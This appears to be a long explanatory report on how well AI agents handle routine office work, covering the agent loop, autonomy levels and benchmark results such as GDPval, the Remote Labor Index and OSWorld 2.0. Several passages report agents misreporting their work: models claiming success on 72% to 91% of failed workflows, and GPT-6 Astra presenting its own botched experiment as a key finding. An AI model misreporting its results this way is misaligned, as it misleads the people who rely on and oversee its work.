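# AI agents in routine office work: evidence and forecasts for 2027 to 2029

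## What are AI agents, and what is routine knowledge work?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, acting, seeing the result and acting again until it has finished a task. A language model on its own, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. With tools (functions that open a file, search a mailbox or change a record), it can carry out multi-step work on a computer with little supervision. Offices have a lot of this work, and much of it is routine, such as processing requests, updating records and sending standard letters. People often confuse how much of it agents can do at the end of 2026 with how much they will be doing one to three years later. The forecasts cover December 2027 to December 2029, and the evidence runs up to the first week of December 2026.

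Researchers have not agreed on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own steps and use of tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a more usable test, developed to decide which products to catalogue. Its criteria include that a system can make at least three tool calls unaided, can work from a general goal without step-by-step instructions, and has write access to a computer, so that it changes something rather than only conversing. For example, a chatbot into which a clerk pastes an email does not qualify.

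In a hypothetical case, a furniture supplier emails a company's accounts department to complain that it was underpaid. The supplier billed $9,000 for 50 chairs at $180 each, and the company paid $8,250. An agent with access to the mailbox, purchase orders and ledger reads the email and finds that the purchase order lists a price of $165 a chair. It then marks the remaining $750 as disputed in the ledger and drafts a reply.

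### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent, and the same steps apply to work in an accounts department. The loop starts with a goal, such as "deal with this supplier's email". The scaffold is the software that runs the loop and gives the model tools, memory and instructions. It assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may access or change, and the goal. It then sends the prompt to the model, which produces either a final message or a request for a tool call.

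In the invoice case, the model's first output is probably a tool call to open the purchase order whose number appears in the email. The model cannot open the order itself, so the scaffold opens it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back. The model's input now holds both the email and the order, and its next output is a tool call to change the ledger entry. The scaffold makes the change and appends the confirmation. Another round saves the draft reply. The model then produces a message with no tool call, such as "I marked $750 as disputed and drafted a reply", and the loop stops. If the closing message is a question instead, the clerk's answer starts a new turn.

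That stopping rule separates an agent from older office automation. ByteByteGo's *The Agent Loop* explains that in a fixed workflow the developer decides in advance how many steps run, whereas in an agent the model's output ends the loop (developers usually cap the number of rounds as well). A fixed workflow that matches invoices to orders would flag the $750 and halt, but an agent can go on to search the mailbox for an explanation. An agent can also stop too soon, because nothing in the loop guarantees that the work is right. For this reason, *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems for digital work, treats verification as a separate element, in which a program, a person or another model has to compare the result with what the requester wanted.

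Bolin and the survey call the scaffold a "harness", while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools together with the code that joins them to the model. The scaffold determines how the agent reaches other programs. It may use a connector, which is a software link to something like a mailbox, or computer use, which means operating the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. The scaffold also manages the limit on how much text the model can handle at once. The prompt grows with each tool call, so a long job can reach that limit. Codex replaces the accumulated history with a shorter version once it passes a threshold. This hardly matters for a single email, but the shortened history could omit the line that settles a dispute spanning forty emails.

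Test results therefore reflect both the model and its scaffold. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, describe a test of design work that ran some agents on a Linux desktop. Photoshop does not work there, so the models had to use a less capable free program. A poor score on that test reflects partly the model and partly the computer setup the testers chose.

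### How much the agent does alone

The company can hand over more or less of the work without changing the model or the tools. It can let the agent only propose a ledger change and the wording of an email, leaving a clerk to make the change and send the email. It can add an approval step, where a person must accept an action before it takes effect. The clerk then sees "mark $750 as disputed" and "send this reply", and clicks to approve each one. Or it can let the agent act alone, in which case the clerk learns of the matter from a log or not at all.

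Engineers have long graded automation in this way; the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A weak agent that does simple calculations unattended has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before each action. So a company's decision to keep or remove approval does not show whether its agent is good enough to work without it.

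Three degrees are enough for the invoice example if they apply to single actions rather than to the whole agent. The company might let the agent read orders and change ledger entries without approval, since a clerk can reverse an entry, but require approval for the email, which nobody can unsend. A similar mixture seems to have been normal in early 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by customers' agents and found some form of human involvement behind 73% of them, while only 0.8% looked irreversible. It gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. The figures are rough because Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls and could not see any review that happened later in a customer's systems.

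Approval steps have a known weakness that Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping. A clerk who approves forty replies a day may stop reading them, and reading them all carefully takes up some of the time the agent saved. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had changed how they supervised the agent rather than stopped supervising it. That is plausible for programmers, who often have the work in front of them, but it is much less clear whether the same would happen in an accounts department.

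### What "routine" means

Economists defined routine work before AI agents existed. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) calls a task routine if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Its standard office examples are record-keeping and calculation. A task is non-routine if nobody understands its rules well enough to program them, a point the paper illustrates with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "We can know more than we can tell". Legal writing and medical diagnosis are non-routine in this sense, but so is reading a scrawled amount on a cheque, which most adults do without thinking. The paper predicts that computers will replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in non-routine ones. American data from 1960 to 1998 were consistent with this. The labour going into routine tasks fell from the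 1970s on, most of all in the industries that computerised fastest.

By that definition, handling the disputed invoice is only partly routine. Making the ledger entry is routine, but the paper lists "responding to discrepancies" as problem-solving work, for which computers increase demand. This distinction was sensible in 2003. Language models have since blurred it because they learn from examples and don't depend on hand-written instructions. A model can draft a tactful letter to a supplier even though no one has managed to write down the rules of tact.

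For agents, it is more useful to define routine knowledge work loosely, as computer-based work that recurs in a similar form and follows procedures that people can largely state. The whole invoice case qualifies, including the dispute, because similar complaints arrive every week and an experienced clerk could write most of the procedure on one page.

The difficulty is in the word "largely". Suppose that in March the purchasing manager agreed to the new price of $180 by phone and confirmed it in an email that never reached the accounts mailbox. The agent has read the purchase order and done the arithmetic correctly, but its refusal is still wrong. Or suppose that everyone in the department knows, though no manual mentions it, that this supplier gets the benefit of the doubt on small sums because it once delivered over a holiday weekend. Xu and colleagues use the term "openness" for the extent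 to which an agent must discover the relevant information and rules while it is working because nobody specified them beforehand. Clerks learn such things over months on the job, but an agent has only what is in its prompt and what its tools can reach.

Exceptions can take up far more labour than their number suggests. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002) describes how Cabot Bank, then one of the twenty largest in the United States, computerised its cheque processing in the 1990s. About 3% of cheques needed individual attention for reasons such as a closed account, a stop-payment order or a suspicious signature. Before the changes, 650 people handled 65,000 of these exceptions a day, or 100 each. Ordinary deposit processing needed 67 workers per million cheques. If that figure also refers to a day's volume, as it seems to, an exception took about 150 times as much labour as an ordinary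 cheque. Even an agent that handled the other 97% perfectly would not have reduced the work of those 650 people.

So "routine" does not mean "easy for AI", and tests may overstate how well agents handle routine work. Brand and Burnham note that the three sets of test tasks they reviewed all lack wider business context, such as a company's policies and processes. But a company can also change the work to make it easier for agents. Autor and colleagues cite Herbert Simon's remark, made about manual tasks, that control of the environment is a substitute for flexibility. This seems to hold in offices too. If the company requires suppliers to file disputes through a form and managers to record every price change in the purchase order, the invoice becomes easier to handle even if the model stays the same.

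### Tasks and jobs

*The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer has assigned to one person and can rearrange. An agent that can settle disputed invoices can do one task in an accounts clerk's job. The clerk also chases late payers, trains the new colleague and explains the month's figures to a manager.

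Cabot Bank shows how loose the connection between the two can be. The bank introduced the same imaging technology on two floors. In deposit processing, managers split one job into several narrower ones, while in exceptions they gave each clerk all the problems of a given account. Previously, a stop-payment order and an overdraft on the same cheque had gone to different people. This reorganisation cut the number of exceptions workers from 650 to 530 before the imaging system was running, and a year after the system came in, the number was 470. In this case, about two-thirds of the reduction in staff came from reorganising the work and a third from the imaging system, and testing the software could not have revealed either share.

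Brand and Burnham expect something similar if AI scores highly on today's tests of professional tasks. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, so their jobs would change considerably but not disappear.

### Capability, adoption and effect

Capability, adoption and effect are separate questions about the invoice agent, and each needs different evidence. Capability is what agents can do when tested, such as how many of a hundred disputed invoices the agent settles correctly. Adoption is how widely organisations use agents. A stricter measure counts only use in production, meaning in real operations rather than trials. Effect is what that use changes in output, profit and jobs. An agent may pass the test but go unused because the auditors object. A company may also use it every day and see no change in costs, because its clerks spend the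 saved hours on the backlog.

People sometimes use AI agents for less than the agents can do, though this gap is hard to measure. Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In real use of Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic concludes that users give models less autonomy than the models can handle. The two figures do not prove this, as Anthropic partly concedes, because the five hours are a person's working time and the 42 minutes are the machine's. An agent might do a five-hour job in twenty minutes. The longest turns provide better evidence because they lengthened steadily in late 2025, whereas one would expect a jump at each new model if capability had been the only limit.

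Confusing capability with adoption or effect does the most harm in forecasts. Staufer and colleagues report an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI agents could automate $2.9 trillion in US economic value by 2030. As they describe it, the estimate is based on how automatable the work in each sector is, so it is a judgement about capability, although the dollar amount and date make it look like a forecast of effect. They also cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents said that their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. This does concern adoption, but experimenting with agents is far from using them in production. A forecast of effect would also need to estimate how many firms will have agents in production by 2030, on which tasks, and what those firms will do with the hours they save.

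## How much professional work can agents finish to an acceptable standard?

Several groups have tried to measure this by giving agents work that people are normally paid to do and checking whether the result is good enough. Their scores vary widely but are compatible, because the tests differed in what the agents received, who graded the work and what counted as success. In one test from October 2025, experts rated nearly half of the best model's work as at least as good as a professional's. In another from the same month, the best agent scored 2.5%. A year later, Epoch AI gave the leading models 65% on tasks from its own office, but said it would not have accepted any of the work as it stood.

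### Tasks with everything in the folder

The figure of nearly half comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office work. It covers 44 occupations, which are the mostly digital ones with the largest total wage bills in each of the nine sectors that individually contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into tasks. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or slide deck that the professional produced. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

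Other experts in the same occupation graded the work. They saw the request and a set of unlabelled versions, some by people and some by models, and ranked them. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its version beat or tied the professional's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. The experts could sometimes guess which version was whose, as OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The top score is more than a year old. OpenAI's models had been improving on the test at a roughly steady rate, and several generations have come out since, so the best models of December 2026 would very probably score well above 50%.

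A win or a tie in such a score records an expert's preference between two versions, which doesn't show whether either is acceptable. An expert can prefer the professional's slides for their layout even though the model's would have done the job, or rate two reports as equal when both need another hour's work. Two experts judging the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time, so whether a model's work counts as "as good as a professional's" depends quite heavily on which expert judges it.

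Most models lost mainly because they had not fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mostly on formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its files into images and look at them before finishing. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, cut the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%, and raised its score by five percentage points. Some of the model's apparent limitations were therefore due to the lack of an instruction to check its work.

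A bigger reservation about GDPval is that the request and its files contain everything the agent needs. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on a lot of unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or talking to other people. They concede that in real life it often takes effort to find out what the task is, and the model did worse when they ran a version with less context. If the disputed invoice were a GDPval task, the files would include the purchasing manager's email about the new price, but the clerk's difficulty is that nobody in accounts knows the email exists.

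Patwardhan and colleagues compared their measure of how digital an occupation is with an established economic measure of the kinds of task it involves. They found that more digital occupations involved more non-routine thinking and less routine work. GDPval therefore leans towards lawyers, analysts and managers, and includes less clerical work than a reader might expect from its 44 occupations.

### Whole projects for a client

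A freelance project is a larger piece of work, and the client can refuse to pay for it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected past projects, mostly from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, and kept 240 for the *Remote Labor Index*. Each includes the brief, the input files and the professional's delivered work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took over 100 hours and some cost over $10,000.

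Three graders compare the agent's version of each project with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work commissioned. Mazeika and colleagues call the share of projects accepted the "automation rate". They first tried grading with rubrics, which are lists of requirements, but found that an agent's work could meet every requirement and still fall short of professional standards.

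When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Before that round, no agent had passed more than 4.2%. With 240 projects, the margin of error from chance alone on the 15.8% score runs from about 12% to 21%. Fable 5's lead over the older agents is much too large to be luck, but the five-project difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could well be.

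The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year reflects improvements in the agents' tools and working setup as well as in the models. In the July round, the agents ran in Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that programmers use every day, with an added tool for computer use and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. They had up to 24 hours per project. Because agents tend to overrate their own work, a second agent inspected each piece as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results but gives no separate figure for it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise came from better models. That matters for forecasts that extrapolate model progress, but not for a company that only wants the work done, since it can use the better scaffold along with the better model.

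The July agents were not especially cheap, either. The testers allowed $50 of computing per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. If Fable 5 had used its full allowance every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with the $633 a freelancer charged for the average project in the set. The true figure must be lower, because the testers set the limits so that most projects would finish within them. Still, an agent that succeeds one time in six has to be very cheap per attempt to save money, and someone has to review the failed attempts too.

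Many of the 240 projects are also very different from routine office work. They include 3D models of jewellery, animated advertisements, architectural drawings, sound effects and video games. These projects require accurate visual perception and specialised software, both of which agents have long struggled with, so in that respect the test is probably harder for them than office work. It is easier in another respect, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with the client or working in a team, and office work involves a lot of both. I don't know how to convert 15.8% into a figure for an accounts department, and the low score is poor evidence that agents cannot process invoices.

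The July round also came before Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best automation rate in December 2026 is probably higher than 15.8%.

### Why the automated judge was wrong

Human grading is slow, and experts in GDPval took more than an hour on each comparison. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge is an agent that opens and inspects both versions of the work, then decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center calibrated the judge on four earlier agents, adjusting it until it accepted about as much of their work as people had (3.3%). The Center then used the judge to grade two newer models.

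The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had accepted 6.25%, overstating the acceptance rate by a factor of 2.9. For Opus 4.8 it accepted 18.8%, where people had accepted 8.3%, an overstatement by a factor of 2.3.

One of the projects shows how this can happen. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a misshapen, untextured block. Anyone who opens the 3D file can see this immediately, but opening it requires 3D software, which agents operate badly. A judge that cannot use the software reliably has to grade the work from the picture. The Center for AI Safety concludes that an AI judge has the same weaknesses as the AI workers it grades.

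The calibration probably made things worse. The failures of the agents that Mazeika and colleagues tested in 2025 were often crude, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. If the four calibration agents failed in similar ways, a judge could match the human acceptance rate on their work and still be poor at spotting the more polished failures that newer models produce.

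The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human results, so it is useful for comparing two agents but not much use for measuring how good either one is. GDPval also has an automated grader, which agrees with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than they agree with each other. However, an average agreement rate can hide a bias in favour of the newest models, which would distort estimates of AI progress. Patwardhan and colleagues do not regard the grader as a full substitute for experts.

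Human grading may also be unreliable. Graders in the Remote Labor Index agreed with each other 94.4% of the time in 2025, but chance alone can produce high agreement when nearly all the work fails. Two graders who each accepted one piece in forty at random would agree about 95% of the time. The graders also had at most 20 minutes to assess a project that had typically taken a professional more than a day. In that time they could easily notice that a house changes shape between two drawings, but they might miss a wrong formula in a large spreadsheet. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

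### Why 65% is a failed task

Epoch AI used a rubric to test whether AI could do the jobs of Epoch's own employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help. These conditions are much closer to a real job than a test that supplies everything in one folder, but the job is still unusual, and 11 tasks from one small research organisation are weak evidence for general conclusions.

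*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would be content to hand a task over only at 100%. It would have rejected any of this work or asked for changes if a person had submitted it.

The 65% figure may overstate how close the models are to doing the job, because the requirements they met may have been the easy ones. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on how much text the models under study could produce that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A report like that may earn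 credit for a sensible question, tidy charts and clear prose while misleading its reader about the main point.

Suppose a task has 20 requirements and an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one. Its average rubric score is 95%, but it meets all 20 requirements only 36% of the time. If that chance rises to 99%, the share of fully acceptable work rises to 82%. The exact numbers mean little because real failures are not independent, and an agent that misunderstands the request will miss several requirements at once. Still, average scores can rise for a long time while almost no work is fully acceptable, and then a few more points can make a large difference. This is one reason to interpret both high rubric scores and low acceptance rates with caution.

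Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still be worth having. Patwardhan and colleagues analyzed a scenario in which an expert tries the model, tries again if the result is poor, and does the task alone if nothing usable comes out. They found that this could save time and money compared with working unaided. But the expert has to find the faults first, and agents are bad at pointing them out. Zapier, which sells tools for connecting office programs, runs a test of business workflows that span several applications. It counts a workflow as done only if every check passes, and treats partial credit as a diagnostic. In one analysis in Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, Anthropic's Opus had reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Google's Gemini in 91%.

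Fable 5.1 now completes one of Epoch's tasks, producing a basic chart, to an acceptable standard on the first try most of the time. Epoch has removed the task from its test and partly automated that step in its daily work. This is sensible for an employer, but it affects how to read the 65% average, which covers only the remaining tasks. If a test's developers remove each task that AI masters, the test will always consist of work that AI has not mastered. Somebody probably still checks the charts, since they are not always acceptable and the step is only partly automated.

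In November 2026 Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees. The six included the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI capability. The models may have improved a lot without reaching the standard, but the result shows that a model can rank highest in general capability and still not produce work that this employer would accept without changes.

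### Which occupations belong in the test

Scores also depend on which occupations a benchmark covers, and people disagree about which to include. APEX-Agents covers only banking, consulting and law, while Agents' Last Exam, like GDPval, aims to cover a wide range of occupations.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that a test of the best models should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most, rather than aim for breadth. They criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. In their view, AI's impact is very uneven and will become more so, and many tasks already do not justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks from areas such as chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and law. They deliberately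 left out government and real estate.

Excluding work that is not valuable enough seems reasonable in a test that tracks the best models, but it is the wrong choice for assessing routine office work. Many people in government offices and estate agencies process applications, update records and send standard letters, and a test that excludes these tasks misses much of the relevant work. Price still matters for such work, since settling a $750 dispute cannot cost $150 in computing. The important question is therefore whether a cheap model can do the work, but record scores nearly always come from expensive ones.

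None of these tests represents an ordinary week's work in an accounts department. Simulations of a whole working day, with a mailbox and colleagues, come closer to doing so.

### How one report could get three different grades

| Test | What the agent receives | Who judges | What counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A complete request with its files | Experts in the occupation, comparing unlabelled versions | A win or tie against the professional's version | 47.6% (October 2025) |
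| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief with its files | Three graders acting as the client | Work the client would accept, at least as good as the professional's | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | A new employee's context and accounts | Epoch, by its standard for staff | Share of requirements met, with 100% needed for acceptance | 65% (October 2026) |

Suppose a finance manager wants a short report on customers who paid late last quarter. One large customer had a written extension, so its payment was not late. In a test like GDPval, the agent is given the letter granting the extension, reads it and gets the total right. An expert might well prefer the agent's report to a colleague's.

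In another version of the task, the letter is in the mailbox of a salesman who has left the company. The agent doesn't look there, so its total is $40,000 too high, but the report is as clear and well laid out as before. A grader with a list of 20 requirements finds that the report meets 17 of them and gives it 85%. The finance manager remembers the extension and sends the report back, so it earns no credit in a count of accepted work. An automated judge that reads the report without opening the mailbox might pass it.

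The agent is the same in each of these cases. A company that says its model performs at the level of a professional and a sceptic who says AI fails at nearly all real jobs may therefore both be citing sound tests.

### What passes and what fails

The projects that agents completed in the first round of the Remote Labor Index were mostly creative. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and designed logos and advertisements. They also did well at writing reports, collecting data from websites and programming interactive charts. Scale AI, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, said agents tended to be good at making something new from a simple prompt, but bad at complex editing or at following a precise brief with many steps.

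Epoch found almost the reverse a year later. The models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worst on open-ended ones. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but designed a graphic with far too much information, while a human designer produced a simple chart.

Better models account for some of the difference, as agents now follow long briefs much more reliably. But the two findings may not conflict much, because an agent's success may depend more on how many answers are acceptable than on whether the work is creative. Many different sound effects would suit a retro game, and a client with no fixed idea will accept most of them. Epoch's graphic was also creative work, but it had to match a style that nobody had fully written down and make one particular point to a reader.

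It also matters whether the agent can check its own work. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that could not verify and correct their work, above all in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the product or using it. Code and calculations are easier to check, because an agent can run a program or add up a column of figures again. By July 2026, how long a task took a person did not predict whether an agent would succeed. Agents could finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or try out a real-time game.

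Routine office work suits agents fairly well because it consists mainly of text and numbers, which they can reread and recalculate, and because a standard letter or ledger entry usually has to meet written requirements. Given a complete file, the best agents of late 2026 can probably draft the letter and make the entry to an acceptable standard most of the time, much as Fable 5.1 produces Epoch's basic charts. They are less reliable when the file is incomplete, for example when it lacks the purchasing manager's email.

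## How well do agents handle email, office software and a full working day?

In a real office, the supplier's complaint arrives among dozens of other emails, without the purchase order in a folder beside it. An agent has to notice that the email needs action, open the right programs, find the facts and send a reply the company can stand by. Researchers have built simulated offices to test these steps, separately and together. In one that simulates a nine-hour working day, the best model completed about 70% of the days correctly in December 2026, while most models completed fewer than 20%.

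### Connectors and computer use

An agent can reach the company's ledger through a connector or through the screen. A connector gives the agent named functions for tasks such as looking up an order or marking an amount as disputed. The agent calls a function and receives the record as text. When the agent works through the screen, which is called computer use, the scaffold sends the model a screenshot, the model responds with a click or typing, and the scaffold sends a new screenshot.

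Connectors are fast and exact, and a company can provide a function that lets the agent read the ledger without providing one that lets it pay suppliers. But a developer has to build a connector for each program, and the agent can do only what its functions allow. Computer use avoids that work. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) pointed out that the model could work across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs without a separate integration for each. The benefit is probably greatest for old internal systems, because nobody is likely to write connectors for them.

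A connector doesn't make office work easy, though. In *OfficePrism*, a paper written for a conference next year, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2027) gave agents 420 requests, each confined to one department of a simulated company with 75 employees. The agents called functions instead of operating a screen, and had between 135 and 198 to choose from, depending on the department. To switch on an out-of-office message for the head of the design department, for example, an agent had to find the department, identify its head, list that person's email accounts and turn on the message for the primary one.

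Liu and colleagues tested 124 combinations of model, scaffold and way of presenting the functions. They counted a request as done only if both the database and the agent's answer were correct. Success rates ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%. Every combination did best on requests with a single direct aim, and nearly all did worst on requests that combined several elements, such as filtering records, acting on a condition and checking the result.

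Agents do worse on AutomationBench, Zapier's test of workflows that span several applications. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that Astra scored 41.4%, compared with 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 18.1% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is fast progress for one generation of models, but Astra still got at least one thing wrong in more than half of the workflows.

### Long tasks on the screen

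The original OSWorld test has desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes each. It leaves little room to measure further progress, since the top score on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) was 90.2% in August. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours.

In one of these, the agent has to claim back an expense. It follows instructions in a PDF, operates an old reimbursement portal, extracts the right amount from messy receipts and traces the order through an email account and a bank account. It also has to recover some of the employee's missing details from an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the facts. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can clear up, so the agent has to stop and ask.

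Each task has about 27 checkpoints. Companies usually quote the partial score, which is the average share of checkpoints an agent meets. Epoch AI charts a stricter figure, the share of tasks in which the agent meets every checkpoint. When XLANG Lab published the test in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. The same model had scored 83.5% on the two-minute tasks.

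| Agent | Partial score | Tasks completed in full | Time or cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June 2026) | 54.8% | 20.6% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | – | about 75 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | about 40 minutes |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | $15.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | – |

The rows are not strictly comparable. OpenAI ran its two models on the tasks that work without internet access, and the times come from a simulation of how fast the models respond. Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard, notes that Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1.

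Astra takes 40 minutes where a person takes 1.6 hours, and the person can do something else in the meantime, but the agent usually doesn't finish the job. Sai, made by a company that helped to develop the test, had almost the same partial score as Astra and completed 28% of the tasks. If Astra's mistakes are spread in a similar way, it leaves something missing or wrong in about seven tasks out of ten, and somebody has to find out what. Sai costs $15.70 an attempt, about as much as 1.6 hours of labour at $10 an hour. At its 28% completion rate, that comes to about $56 per completed task, not counting time spent checking.

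Agents also differ in how many steps they need to reach similar scores. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) shows Claude Opus 4.7 rising from 20.3% to 49.1% when the limit increased from 150 steps to 500. GPT-5.5 scored 46.7% with 150 steps and gained less than three points from the extra 350. A company that pays for each step would find the two models very different, although their final scores were nearly equal.

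XLANG Lab found that agents generally carried out individual actions well but lost track of the task as a whole. They dropped constraints that the user had stated, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. None of these failures is specific to working through a screen, which may be why the agents in OfficePrism also did worse as requests became more complicated. A company that switches from computer use to connectors should save time, but it shouldn't expect these errors to go away.

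These figures stop in early September, and newer models are probably somewhat better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements in its November models. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* leaderboard has GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% on version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional workflows.

### Documents and spreadsheets

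An agent can often edit an ordinary office file directly by writing a short program, without using the connector or the screen. Microsoft Research's *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested this on 200 practical tasks from China's national computer exam, covering Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The grading software checks thousands of details, such as whether a particular heading has the right font. Codex with GPT-5.5 earned 68.8% of the points and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 earned 53.0%. Solutions that exam candidates had shared online earned 95.5%.

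The agents' programs ran without crashing 98% to 99% of the time, so the lost points came from programs that ran but edited the document incorrectly. An office could easily miss these errors because the file still opens normally. Both models are now well behind the best ones. The test is also mostly about appearance, with formulas, pivot tables and conditional formatting making up only 2.4% of the grading criteria.

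Getting the numbers right in a large spreadsheet seems to be much harder. MBABench 2.0 has 101 tasks in which an agent must build a financial model. The best result that Snorkel AI lists is 15.8%, for OpenAI's Astra running in Codex. Astra running in ChatGPT passed only 7.9%, so the scaffold apparently doubled the score. Few clerks build financial models, and a table of late payments is much simpler, but the result suggests that a model that can prove theorems may still need supervision when it works on a spreadsheet.

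In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, another test on office software, every model was much cheaper and faster than the human workers, but none produced files close to the quality of the workers' files.

### Which emails need something done?

In most tests somebody tells the agent what to do, but an agent managing a mailbox has to work out for itself which messages require action. Most don't, because a colleague has already answered, the request is for someone else, or the message is only for information.

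*AutoBuddy*, a Microsoft study by Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026), simulated six months at a company and hid 120 tasks in its employees' mail, chat, calendars and files. The agent receives one employee's workspace as it stood on a given day. It first reads everything with read-only access and lists the tasks that appear to be outstanding. It then carries out each task in a separate session. Chen and colleagues compare the mailboxes, documents and business records before and after, and disregard the agent's own account of its changes.

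Some of the tasks depend on a rule that the request does not mention. In one, an engineer has to recommend the best of three training runs for an AI model. Run B has the best result, but the lab allows comparisons only between runs that used the same data. Run B used more than the others, so the right answer is Run A.

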